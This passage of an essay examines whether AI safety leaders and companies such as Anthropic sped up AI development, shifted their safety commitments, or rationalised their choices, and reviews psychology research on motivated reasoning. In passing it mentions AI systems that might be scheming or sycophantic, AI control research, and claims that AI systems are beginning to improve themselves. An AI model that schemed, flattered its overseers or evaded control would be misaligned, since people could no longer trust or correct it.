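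A smaller change is a clearer case of drift. In 2023 Anthropic also wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, and the policy it published that month didn't publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson told a journalist that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. By February 2026 Anthropic was describing its original plan as a hope rather than a commitment, writing that it had "intentionally left" the later levels largely undefined and had "hoped" to develop them.

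Anthropic's complaint about politics has a similar weakness. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers over inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, arguing that AI safety was too new to have established good practice. It gave the bill weak support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. One state bill can't explain the mood in Washington, and in 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a plan to ban state AI laws for ten years. But a company that tried to soften a binding rule has less right to cite the absence of binding rules when it drops its own. Another commenter under Karnofsky's post made the broader point that companies shouldn't treat political will as something they can't influence. If Anthropic thinks a pause would be good, its leaders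 can help create demand for one by saying so.

### Whether there was a standard to abandon

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who now thinks the AI safety community was wrong to help start Anthropic, argued that its founders had been "moderate accelerationists" all along. Ellen said they scaled up OpenAI's language models as fast as they could and then founded a rival that competed on capabilities, and that no safety research they did could make up for the time lost. Ellen sees a pattern, beginning with DeepMind, in which people who distrust the last company start a new one, recruit staff and donors who care about safety, and then come to depend on a technology giant. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

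Ellen also accuses Anthropic's leaders of weakening their commitments, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were accelerationists all along. If they always meant to race, they had no real standard to weaken, and the complaint should be that they misled people. If they did change, at least some of their early caution was real. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is hard to explain if the company only wanted to race. Ellen acknowledges that the post is one-sided, and that someone could argue Anthropic kept its original commitments through 2024 because none of its new models was a major advance on its competitors'. Anthropic's own description of Claude 3 Opus makes the model sound like a larger advance than that argument allows.

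Ngo objects that Amodei's racing on behalf of OpenAI did much to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing on behalf of Anthropic. He calls this a blind spot in Anthropic's public discussions, and the text of *Core views* supports him. Anthropic wrote there that some of its founders had worked out the scaling laws, and that their team had then led the training of GPT-3, which it called arguably the first modern large language model. It also warned that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races", but didn't discuss whether its founders' work had helped to start one.

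Amodei's position on leading also seems to have changed twice. At OpenAI in 2019, he wanted to extend the company's lead and be slow to release what it built. Anthropic's leaders later said the company should stay close to the front without racing ahead. Since 2024, Anthropic has released models it describes as advancing the frontier. Each position has some merit, but if a leading company makes its rivals hurry, which was the reported reason for staying second, that counts against both what Amodei did in 2019 and what Anthropic does now.

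In *Core views* (2023), Anthropic also said that it should always act as if alignment might be nearly or completely impossible, unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. In July 2025 Amodei said that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. Both statements could be true, but the 2023 rule required evidence that control was possible, while Amodei was asking for evidence that it wasn't. In December 2024 the head of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team had said that one of the company's own experiments suggested alignment wouldn't be easy.

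Anthropic's employees give different reasons for working there. Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He says the old policy made many departments work together on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts Anthropic would have made them so strong without it. He isn't sure the filters were worth all the effort. Ngo notes that other employees talk about alignment, beating OpenAI or beating China. Different people can have different reasons for taking the same job, so this variety isn't a shifting standard. A critic would have to show that one person's reason changed after the old one failed. One critic has suggested that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, which would make such a change easy to see.

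### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

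The essay's call for everyone to slow down came seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it follows the division the company made in February between what it would do alone and what it would do only with others. The promise to admit evaluators builds on *Core views*, where Anthropic had said it would let an independent organisation test its models. Amodei also linked his proposal to a recent development, writing that AI systems were starting to improve themselves "across the industry".

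Karnofsky had taken a different view in February. He wrote that he didn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He was speaking for himself, so this is a disagreement between two senior people at Anthropic and doesn't show that the company changed its position. Altman's reply is mild evidence for Amodei's view, though so far it is only a promise.

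Outsiders will see whether the evaluators arrive and what Anthropic lets them examine. It will be much harder to hold Anthropic to its call for a slower pace, because the call commits it to nothing until others agree. Seven years earlier, Amodei told his colleagues at OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible. He could have been right both times, since circumstances have changed, but a full account of his views would include whether he now thinks the earlier advice was a mistake.

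### A commenter who admitted shifting the goalposts

In the discussion of Ellen's post, a defender of the AI companies was unusually frank about changing arguments. The defender first argued that slowing AI down matters less than having people who care about the risk at the leading companies. Ellen asked what difference that concern had made when Amodei's team enlarged GPT. The defender conceded that GPT-3's release had clearly sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety, and added, "You could credibly accuse me of shifting the goalposts here". The defender now argued that it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come out sooner, because language models would otherwise have arrived when there was more computing power to scale them up with.

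The admission helps because readers can see that the test is new and ask whether it is a good one. But the new test doesn't answer Ellen's question. If early release was good because it used up an overhang, it would have been just as good if a company that cared nothing about safety had done it. The defender still believed that concerned people at the frontier made an important difference, and the new argument doesn't support that belief.

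The defender also didn't name anything learned since then that would justify the change. The overhang argument was already years old, and it became useful just when the earlier argument ran into trouble. Ellen pointed out that the boom in language models had led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips. The defender agreed that the boom had advanced AI chips but thought the argument still held. Enough extra chips would cancel the benefit, so the defender needed to say how many that would take.

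Ellen, too, should have been less certain in claiming that scaling GPT and founding Anthropic each shortened the time to advanced AI so much that nothing else the founders did could compensate. Nobody can be sure of that without some estimate of the effect involving Nvidia, which Ellen raised but admitted was too complicated to model soundly.

Admitting that the standard shifted isn't enough. The defender could have shown that the new standard wasn't just convenient by applying it to someone on the other side. If releasing a powerful model early is good because it uses up hardware, then Meta, whose chief AI scientist dismissed the danger, would have deserved praise if it had released a model like GPT-3 in 2020. A defender who wouldn't say that about Meta doesn't hold the new standard.

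## Weighing admissions, silence and changes of course

Admissions are most useful when they come from the people whose actions are in dispute. In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that almost none of the people with the most influence over the field have written a retrospective on their own role. He names Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Shulman and Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI. The complaint is largely fair, but some of them have admitted more than he mentions, and at least one confession circulating online may never have been made.

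### Yudkowsky on OpenAI and on himself

In a 2021 Twitter thread about how much respect billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that "the 'OpenAI' launch trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, so the net effect of their lives was the harm from launching OpenAI "plus a rounding error". He put most of the blame on Musk, who he thought had wrecked a budding spirit of cooperation by turning AI into a contest over who would get it.

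In the thread, Yudkowsky gives a verdict but little of his reasoning. One reader wrote that, to an outsider, OpenAI seemed to have quickly settled safety advocates' concerns about the launch, and that if it hadn't, Yudkowsky should have explained why. His verdict covers only the people who launched the company. A critic applied it more widely, arguing that if the launch did as much harm as Yudkowsky says, even a small contribution to that harm from popularising AI safety would outweigh any good the movement has done. If Altman is right that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI, the verdict would condemn Yudkowsky too, but Altman's claim is doubtful.

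In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that "by his own admission" Yudkowsky had mainly got people interested in AI, helped OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence, and made the situation dramatically worse. Such an admission would confirm much of Altman's post, but the commenter didn't quote it. Someone who replied could vaguely remember only a tweet saying that everyone had been getting along until Musk blew it up. That sounds like the 2021 thread, in which Yudkowsky was blaming someone else. The reported admission shouldn't be used against him until someone finds the source.

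He did admit to a different mistake much earlier. In essays published in 2008, he wrote that as a young man he had wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that anything so intelligent would also be good. He later realised that if he had succeeded, he might have destroyed the world. Few people in this argument have written so bluntly about their own errors. But the essays are about a machine he never built, and they appeared two years before DeepMind existed, so they can't cover the introductions and recruits that critics now hold against him.

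On 1 April 2022, according to TIME (2023), Yudkowsky "admitted defeat", announcing that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and putting humanity's chances of survival at zero. Ngo sees this as a step towards the reckoning he wants, but thinks it focused too much on whether researchers would solve alignment and too little on the people pushing the field in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky admitted that he had failed to prevent the danger, but not that he had helped cause it.

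MIRI's own ambitions are harder to establish. Wei Dai, who has criticised its plan to build a self-improving AI, can't find any clear retraction of the plan until long after 2013. He also says that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, told him MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Another commenter doubted that MIRI was still planning this in 2016, because Yudkowsky has said in an interview that he "did my crying in 2015", which the commenter took to mean he had already lost hope. But people who have lost hope often carry on with their plans, so this is weak evidence about what MIRI did next. MIRI's recruiting documents from those years would be much better evidence.

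### Bostrom, Shulman, Karnofsky and Irving

Bostrom and Shulman were writing about the danger of an AI race before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice*, their paper with Stuart Armstrong, first circulated in 2013. It mathematically models a race in which each team can skimp on safety to go faster and the first to finish wins. More teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger, which also increases as the teams learn more about one another's progress. OpenAI met all three conditions because it was an additional team, distrusted the leader and planned to publish its research.

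The paper is good evidence that people in the community could foresee the harm. It isn't an admission, though, because it concerns competition in general and doesn't examine how far its authors' warnings drew anyone into the race. For an admission, Bostrom would have to say how he thinks *Superintelligence* affected Musk and Altman, and whether he would publish it in the same form again.

Shulman worked at MIRI from 2010 to 2013 and, according to a commenter under Ngo's post, now helps manage the portfolio of Aschenbrenner's investment fund. Ngo's impression is that Shulman had ideas similar to Christiano's early on but didn't share them publicly until much later, which makes his influence hard to trace. Shulman also needs to explain how the fund's bet on chip production fits with a model in which haste is the danger. He could say that the fund would have made the investment without him,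 but then he would need to show how likely that was.

Karnofsky has said more than Ngo's list suggests, both about Anthropic's pledge to pause and about the downsides of faster AI progress. But he hasn't said whether the grant to OpenAI, the decision critics raise most often, was a mistake. He has changed course in public before, criticising MIRI at length in 2012 and later making AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy. Ngo says he blames Karnofsky for making a very similar mistake straight after misjudging AGI for eight years, but mostly doesn't blame him for the original misjudgement.

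Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, raised the charge in a 2021 podcast interview. He said the physicist Michael Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't say whether Nielsen was right, but said he hadn't seen the community grapple with the idea much. He was well placed to examine it himself, because Open Philanthropy had helped to fund OpenAI.

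Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, demands much more than a retrospective. Fowler argues that people who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have no skin in the game, and that objective outsiders should re-examine potentially every major decision Karnofsky and Christiano played a part in. Outsiders might well find things that the two men's own accounts would leave out. But this demand also gives Karnofsky a reason to keep quiet, since admitting one mistake would put all his other decisions under review.

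Irving, who pushed DeepMind towards language models, has conceded that technical safety work at AI companies speeds up AI progress as well as improving safety. He wrote this when explaining why he left for Britain's AI Safety Institute. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh the harm were correct in many cases, but "I found them uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo says this is the closest Irving has come to a retrospective. Irving's explanation is candid about his discomfort, but it leaves open whether he thinks that urging DeepMind to catch up with OpenAI was a mistake.

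### What Ngo admits about himself

Ngo asks readers to tell him if he holds other people to a higher standard than himself. He says that prestige helped draw him to OpenAI, and that when Altman argued that rushing towards AGI would help safety, he flinched from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman at his word. He partly blames Altman's manner, which seemed so earnest that discrepancies were easy to explain away, but he also calls his past self sycophantic. He says he deserves little credit for leaving OpenAI, because he left after the company dissolved his team. He would rather be credited for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, where he had less money and prestige.

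Ngo's admissions are unusually specific, and most make him look worse, but they are mainly about his character and motives. He worked on governance at OpenAI, so he gives up less by writing frankly about the company than one of ChatGPT's developers would. One commenter suggested that he too may be following incentives, since his contrarian posts have won him upvotes and probably more respect than he had at OpenAI. Ngo says readers should be more sceptical of him because he urges sacrifice while enjoying money and prestige he gained at the company.

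Ngo also lost a job offer because of his public statements, though not because of the retrospective. He recounts in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that a research organisation called Resolution made the offer in 2026 and then withdrew it because it worried that his public political opinions would make it harder to recruit other researchers.

Sincere remorse can be a poor guide to cause and effect. Ngo advises people to err towards overestimating their own influence, on the grounds that underestimating it is more dangerous. That may be good advice for someone deciding whether to take a job at an AI company, but people who judge their past this way will tend to exaggerate how much they sped up AI. It is also flattering to have mattered, even for the worse, so a researcher who says "I helped to start the race" may be claiming importance as well as accepting blame. The dates of papers and product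 releases are better evidence of what the researcher did. Christiano's retrospective expresses little remorse, but it includes a number that other people can dispute.

### Acts that cost something

An admission means more if the person then behaves differently. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a list from Ngo's first post, which gives strategies he thinks repeat old mistakes. They include trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously, doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities work, and trusting Anthropic too much, as the community once trusted OpenAI. If he is right, the field now sees its past differently but still acts much as it did before.

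In 2018 MIRI decided not to publish most of its research by default, because it worried that its results might help people build more capable AI. The policy hurt the small non-profit, since outsiders couldn't correct its mistakes, potential recruits had less to read, and donors had to take its progress on trust. Ngo considers this a real sacrifice. But the policy doesn't show that MIRI had discovered anything dangerous, and secrecy can also hide a lack of results. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that this line of research had largely failed, so the policy probably kept little from the companies. MIRI deserves credit for applying its worries about capabilities to its own work, but the policy came too late to affect DeepMind's funding or the founding of OpenAI.

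Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is even clearer evidence of sincerity. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares without such a promise. His refusal doesn't show that he was right about the risk, or that colleagues who stayed were insincere. Leaving can also serve other purposes, as when Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over safety and founded a competitor.

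Christiano and Irving both went to work for government institutes that test AI. Ngo gives them only a little credit, because they exchanged one kind of power for another. That seems too strict, since nearly any job that lets a person do something about AI would fail the same test. A reader also corrected Ngo's account of Christiano, who first left OpenAI to start a small non-profit that does alignment theory. He moved into government later and has recently cut back his work there to return to theory. These moves don't show that he regrets his work on RLHF, which he still defends.

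The same reader pointed out that Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, also left OpenAI to join that non-profit. This would be surprising if researchers had built WebGPT mainly to do something that felt important. Ngo answered that the rewards of working at an AGI company diminish after a few years, so leaving is not very inconsistent with his theory. But if joining supports his theory and leaving doesn't count against it, he needs to say what would. One example might be a researcher who leaves after only a few months for a post with no more security or prestige.

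Supporting a pause can also require sacrifice. Ngo praises Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, which called for shutting down the training of large AI models, because he thinks standing up to powerful people is better evidence of integrity than giving money to charity. A volunteer who helps lead PauseAI in Germany commented under Ngo's post that they had quit their job for the cause and had almost no money left. The volunteer admitted that, while writing the comment, they noticed wanting to look good and to hint that somebody should fund them. Even a real sacrifice can bring admiration, so the motives behind it may not be entirely pure.

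Opposing a pause isn't proof of bad faith either. Shulman argues that people will be willing to pause only for so long, and that a voluntary pause now could use up a chance to pause later, when it would matter more. Ngo distrusts arguments of this kind, but someone who believed this one and cared only about safety would oppose an early pause. Shulman's argument would be easier to test if he said which model capabilities would make him want to pause.

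People usually give up much less by signing an open letter than by resigning. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, appeared two months before Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. A signature shows what somebody was willing to endorse at the time. It would be stronger evidence if it came from an employee whose company opposed the letter, or from an executive who then delayed a model. Even then, it wouldn't show that the signer accepted any blame for the race, because somebody can want everyone to slow down and still believe that their own earlier work was harmless.

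### Why silence is hard to read

Until 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, in some cases for life, and from mentioning the agreement itself. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether silent former employees were content or bound by contract. In a 2021 discussion of whether people should be alarmed about OpenAI, a researcher who had left it for DeepMind two years earlier, as Irving had, wrote that people with inside experience and a negative impression felt constrained in what they could say publicly. They also felt conflicted, the researcher wrote, because a critic might now work for a competitor.

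Companies can also discourage employees from speaking when no contract forbids it. The former DeepMind employee who described its guidance on extinction risk says that the communications team monitored everything staff said publicly, to keep secrets and protect the company's reputation. The aim was positive attention or none. If a talk or article seemed likely to cause controversy online, the team refused permission, edited it or sent the speaker for training. Someone who caused controversy anyway would get a stern email or be called to a meeting, and the team would watch them more closely afterwards.

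The former employee said little about DeepMind's distrust of other laboratories, writing that their communications training and instinct for avoiding risk "run too deep even now" for them to say much more. A reader encouraged them to go on. The former employee was writing on a friendly forum and had just criticised the company at some length, so a current employee would probably volunteer even less.

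Ngo points out that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier, and takes this as a sign that people grew used to a gradual change. Some may have, but others may have thought the change was right, objected internally, or left without giving the reason. An outsider who treats the silence as a sign of guilt will also treat a defence as rationalisation and a confession as proof, so the accused has no way to appear innocent. Silence is stronger evidence when a person is free to speak, has been willing to discuss similar matters, and won't answer a specific question that only they can settle.

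Private dissent can look like silence too. A reader asked Ngo how his argument differed from a position that Yudkowsky had apparently set out in an unpublished document in November 2017. Ngo replied that it wasn't very different, and that Yudkowsky had grasped most of it at least intuitively. But he said the community had lacked someone to repeat it in public until everybody knew that everybody else had heard it. If the document says what the reader thinks, Yudkowsky saw the problem early and chose not to press it publicly, which makes him look both wiser and more to blame.

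The silence of people who held back is the hardest to interpret. Jan Kulveit, whose Prague group didn't write up its ideas for making models more capable, argues that people get "~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks publishing might have made the group larger and its members richer and more famous. By the same reasoning, he argues, an even more farsighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and nobody would cite him for his integrity because he wouldn't have been famous enough to notice. The community therefore hears most from people who first did what they now warn against.

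Kulveit thinks this also shifts people's beliefs until the well-paid choice seems harmless or even helpful, and that clever people produce cleverer justifications. In his view, hardly anybody decides to endanger the world for money. Another researcher replied that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but turns it down because he doesn't want to die. Kulveit accepted that some people can do this but thinks they are few, perhaps tens among those he knows. He thinks it is better to fix the incentives than to rely on sacrifice. Ngo would rather build a smaller community that does reward restraint, and is willing to lose people who can't afford it.

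Restraint is hard to reward fairly. Another commenter said that outsiders usually can't tell people who refused to join a laboratory from people who couldn't have got a job there. Somebody suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea, a short code computed from a text without revealing anything about it. Once others had discovered the idea, the researcher could release the text, and anyone could check that it produced the same code. A commenter who had considered doing this for his own ideas answered that proving an idea was good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which isn't worth the effort for work one doesn't plan to do. A hash would also show only that somebody had the idea, which another reader thought was a small part of making it work.

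Kulveit's own group has done better than his slogan suggests. A reader found records showing that it had received about $2 million, and Kulveit replied that its funding had increased in 2026 and that it was growing reasonably fast. This doesn't prove him wrong, though, since donors may have been paying for the research the group did publish.

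## When a reply can fairly be called motivated reasoning

Psychologists have tested a claim close to Kulveit's, that clever people produce cleverer justifications. Critics often dismiss the AI safety community's replies as motivated reasoning or, in Ngo's word, rationalization. The psychologists' results are relevant because that charge is about the speaker's mind as well as the argument.

### What the experiments found

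The social psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the modern theory in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review of earlier experiments. She thought that people who want a particular conclusion still look for arguments that would persuade an impartial observer, and reach that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. In one of her own experiments, people read an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference. If heavy caffeine consumers had known something about caffeine that other people didn't, the men among them should have doubted the article too.

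On Kunda's account, a motivated reasoner can be sincere, so accusing someone of motivated reasoning is different from accusing them of lying. Ngo makes a similar distinction in *What just happened?*. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had divided possible AI systems into saints, sycophants and schemers, and Ngo applies her categories to people as a spectrum from fully sincere to fully scheming. The sycophants in between avoid thinking badly of the powerful, often without noticing.

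Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues asked whether good reasoners are less prone to this. They showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented study, about skin cream for some participants and gun control for others. The numbers were easy to misread. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. A hasty reader compares 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84 per cent of the others (107 of 128), so the figures favour gun control.

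In Kahan's experiment, people who were better with numbers read the table correctly more often when it was about skin cream or when the right answer suited their politics. Being good with numbers didn't help when the right answer suited the other side, so the most numerate people were the most divided. Kahan attributed this to identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group or self-image. According to his blog, the Cultural Cognition Project, few people define themselves by an ideology, but their politics is a fair guide to the groups they belong to.

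Kahan's famous result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, gave the same numbers to 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, on five topics including gun control, health care and illegal immigration. They registered their plan in advance, and one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was representative enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their side, but being good with numbers helped equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the less numerate half did 19 points better when the answer suited them, and the more numerate half only 2 points better. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, though the difference between the halves could have been chance.

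Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful independent replication of Kahan's result, six failures and three mixed results. People disagree about some of these. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and reported reproducing the effect, though the most numerate people weren't more polarised. Since the extra polarisation was the surprising part of Kahan's finding, Stagnaro and colleagues list the later published version as a failure. A guest post on Cultural Cognition Project (2017) asked whether another of the six, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication, since the study was testing a way to reduce bias. The first experiment in *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that people favoured results they agreed with, but was inconclusive about whether numeracy changed this.

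The evidence that people favour their own side in general is much better. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), the psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. They defined bias as judging otherwise identical information more favourably because it supports one's politics. The average correlation was 0.245, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's judgments, and it was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

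None of these studies tested the AI safety community, and they asked people to spend a few minutes on a table or a summary, which is very different from judging a career that has brought them money and friends. Still, critics have some reason to expect bias in the people they accuse, and the same reason to expect it in themselves. The newer evidence doesn't support the idea that clever people are especially prone to this bias, or the hope, common among rationalists, that careful thinkers escape it. In the 2023 experiment, people who were better with numbers gave more correct answers but favoured their own side about as much as everyone else.

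### Different beliefs without bias

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, warned that common experiments often can't show that a motive was at work. In one such design, researchers describe a study with the same methods to everyone but switch its result, so that it pleases some participants and annoys others. If people think better of the study when they like the result, the researchers conclude that politics affected their reasoning. But switching the result also changes other things, including how believable it seems. The notes to a podcast interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe?*, suggest that findings of this kind may come from "plain old boring prior beliefs".

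Suppose Asha and Ben disagree about whether RLHF brought AGI forward by at least six months. Asha thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it did, and Ben thinks 20 per cent. A new study concludes that it did. Both believe that half of such studies are careful and right 90 per cent of the time, and that the other half are careless and right 50 per cent of the time.

Asha would have put the probability of a yes result at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the study is careful, and at 0.5 if it is careless. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives a 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5) = 60 per cent chance that the study is careful. For Ben, the probability of a yes result from a careful study is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so he should put the chance that the study is careful at 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5) = 34 per cent.

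| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the claim before the study | 80% | 20% |
| Thinks the study is careful, if it says yes | 60% | 34% |
| Thinks the study is careful, if it says no | 34% | 60% |
| Believes the claim after a yes | 90% | 37% |
| Believes the claim after a no | 63% | 10% |

Each thinks better of the study when it agrees with them. An experimenter who switched the result would see the pattern that people take for bias, but both have followed the rule perfectly and neither has a stake in the answer. They also change their minds in the same direction, since a yes multiplies the odds that each gives to the claim by 7/3. If Ben read the same study and stayed at 20 per cent, he would have to explain why.

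People can also disagree about the replies to the charge because they started with different beliefs, without either side making excuses. Somebody who has long believed that AGI was coming soon whatever anyone did will find Christiano's defence of his work more plausible than somebody who thinks few people could have built ChatGPT.

The example doesn't clear Ben of motivated reasoning, though. He may have started at 20 per cent because he had worked on RLHF and preferred to think it harmless, which is how Kulveit thinks incentives usually work. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of prior beliefs from that of political loyalty by accounting for what participants already believed about each topic. Participants were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer fitted those beliefs, but still 8.1 points more likely when it suited their political side, so prior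 beliefs didn't explain the whole effect.

### Motives on both sides

A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it matters most when the claim depends on somebody's word. We have to consider Christiano's interest in being believed when he says that he opposed enlarging GPT-2. His motives matter less for his estimate of how many weeks sooner AGI will come because of ChatGPT, since anyone can redo the calculation.

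The people accused have salaries, friends and reputations at the companies, and many have shares. Most of them probably like to think they are helping. Some enjoyed the work. A commenter under Ngo's post remembers Amodei getting excited about machine learning, staying up late to write code and saying that he might be really good at it. The commenter thought this was probably a more authentic motive than anything about overhangs. People could still have this motive after giving away all their money.

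Accusers have motives too. A company gains when the public blames its rival, and an author sells more books if the story has a villain. Ngo thinks Hao often seems to be trying to score points against the tech industry. People who opposed OpenAI from the start may enjoy having been right, and hindsight makes their warnings look clearer than they seemed at the time.

A person's standing within their faction may matter more than any of these. Habryka says that in his immediate circle, having worked at an AI company seriously damages someone's reputation, especially if the job was in capabilities. Another person in that circle tries not to be close to anyone who has worked at one. A third commenter said that in the wider, more professional world of effective altruism, by contrast, company employees enjoy high status because they seem to be the experts and have plenty of money. If identity-protective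 cognition is at work here, it makes people in Habryka's circle more inclined to accept the charge and people in the wider effective altruism world more inclined to reject it.

Critics can easily invent a motive after the fact. Ngo writes that Irving was one of three people he talked to before the research organisation Resolution offered him a job, an offer it later withdrew. An opponent could attribute Ngo's criticism of Irving to a grudge. But Ngo says Resolution withdrew the offer because of his political opinions. His account of what Irving did at DeepMind relies largely on Mallaby's book and published papers, and a grudge would not make it less accurate.

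### Ngo's rule about counterfactuals

Ngo thinks the AI safety community avoided discussing people's motives for too long. In his account, its members were so charitable, and so afraid of criticising powerful people in public, that they never established who was making excuses or lying. He partly set those habits aside in his post, and he gives less weight than rationalists usually do to what people say about their own motives.

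He wants the community to treat appeals to "really-hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals" as rationalization by default. He would exempt people who have shown a lot of integrity, for example enough that others could be confident they would report their employer's bad behaviour or say so if they thought their boss's research plan was harmful. His reasons are that people who make these appeals often hint at a counterfactual without stating it, and that they don't seem to change their minds when they should. He cites the launch of ChatGPT as an event that should have changed some minds.

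One commenter thought the rule would do more harm than good. They agreed that this kind of reasoning is hard and that rationalization probably isn't rare, but saw no great alternative to people honestly doing their best. They thought norms strict enough to exclude everyone who rationalizes from the community would require "way too much conformism" and rule out too many plausibly good strategies.

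Ngo answered that the community had become as rigid as the machine learning establishment of the 2010s. He says that when he talks to people in that establishment about AGI, they may concede every point but then say they can't see how to help and go back to their work. He tells them, and now tells alignment researchers, to find an alternative "or else to go sit on a beach somewhere". The commenter replied that the comparison doesn't fit somebody who believes, as the commenter does, that the community's good work outweighs the harm by a good margin.

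Ngo assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether the community does more harm than good. The reply also doesn't resolve the worry about conformity, because someone would have to decide who has shown enough integrity to qualify for the exception, and that person would probably see integrity most easily in people who agreed with them.

Another commenter thought that worrying about rationalization should lead to the opposite remedy. If people can't trust their own judgment, they should prefer standard methods that others can check, such as ordinary economic reasoning about the effect of one more person or dollar, which is the kind of reasoning Ngo distrusts. Appeals to virtue are harder to check, because people disagree about what the virtues are and how much each matters. The commenter compared this remedy with that of the Calvinists, who believed that human nature was thoroughly corrupt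 and so read the Bible systematically and literally. The commenter added that at least one of the two, Ngo or the commenter, might be making a "sign error", meaning that their advice makes the problem worse.

Ngo's rule would also apply to accusers such as Torres, who claims there would probably be no AGI race without the doomers. Ngo mostly avoids such claims, but he does say that language models were a crucial bottleneck for AI, and whether that is true depends on how far other approaches would have got without them.

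A milder rule would keep most of the benefit without requiring anyone to judge the speaker's motives or integrity. People could treat a hard-to-check counterfactual as unproven until the speaker describes it, gives rough dates and says what would count against it.

### How to attribute a motive

A fair critic first checks whether the argument is sound, because if it is, the speaker's motive hardly matters. Finding a flaw shows only that the speaker made a mistake, not that a motive caused it.

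The critic should then look at several of the speaker's replies, because honest mistakes ought to sometimes hurt the speaker and sometimes help. If somebody makes five independent mistakes, each as likely to help them as to hurt them, the chance that all five help is 1 in 32. But mistakes usually aren't independent, since one false belief, such as that a rival was about to do the same thing, could produce all five. Offering a new excuse every time the last one fails is more suspicious than a run of helpful mistakes, and dated statements like Anthropic's are the best way to check for it. Repeatedly applying a rule to harms but not to benefits is also suspicious.

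The critic should next consider innocent explanations. One commenter under *What just happened?* argues that motivated reasoning explains less than Ngo thinks, and that people mostly disagree because they start from very different assumptions about a subject nobody understands well. Some expect AI systems to do most of the alignment work, perhaps 90 per cent. In that case faster AI does less harm, and a group could do more capabilities work than alignment work and still do more good than harm. Others care less about raising the chance that humanity survives than about making the future good if it does, and they may also be less worried by faster progress. The commenter still thinks there is a good deal of motivated reasoning at Anthropic.

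People also copy one another, and when someone repeats a bad argument they took on trust, that is weak evidence about their motives. Another commenter gave the example of "control", research into preventing an AI from doing harm even if it doesn't share its makers' aims. Redwood Research, a non-profit, worked on control for reasons particular to its own situation. According to the commenter, many junior researchers followed without understanding those reasons and largely wasted their time. The commenter blamed a lack of leadership in the field and called this explanation roughly the reverse of Ngo's story about people chasing prestige.

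A critic should raise motive only after all this, and should say how confident he is. If he says, "I think it's more likely than not that loyalty to the company biased her account", the person accused can answer by pointing to times when she criticised the company. If he just says that she is rationalizing, any reply may sound like more rationalizing. Someone deciding where to work can reasonably act on a suspicion, but a critic needs stronger evidence to accuse a named person in public.

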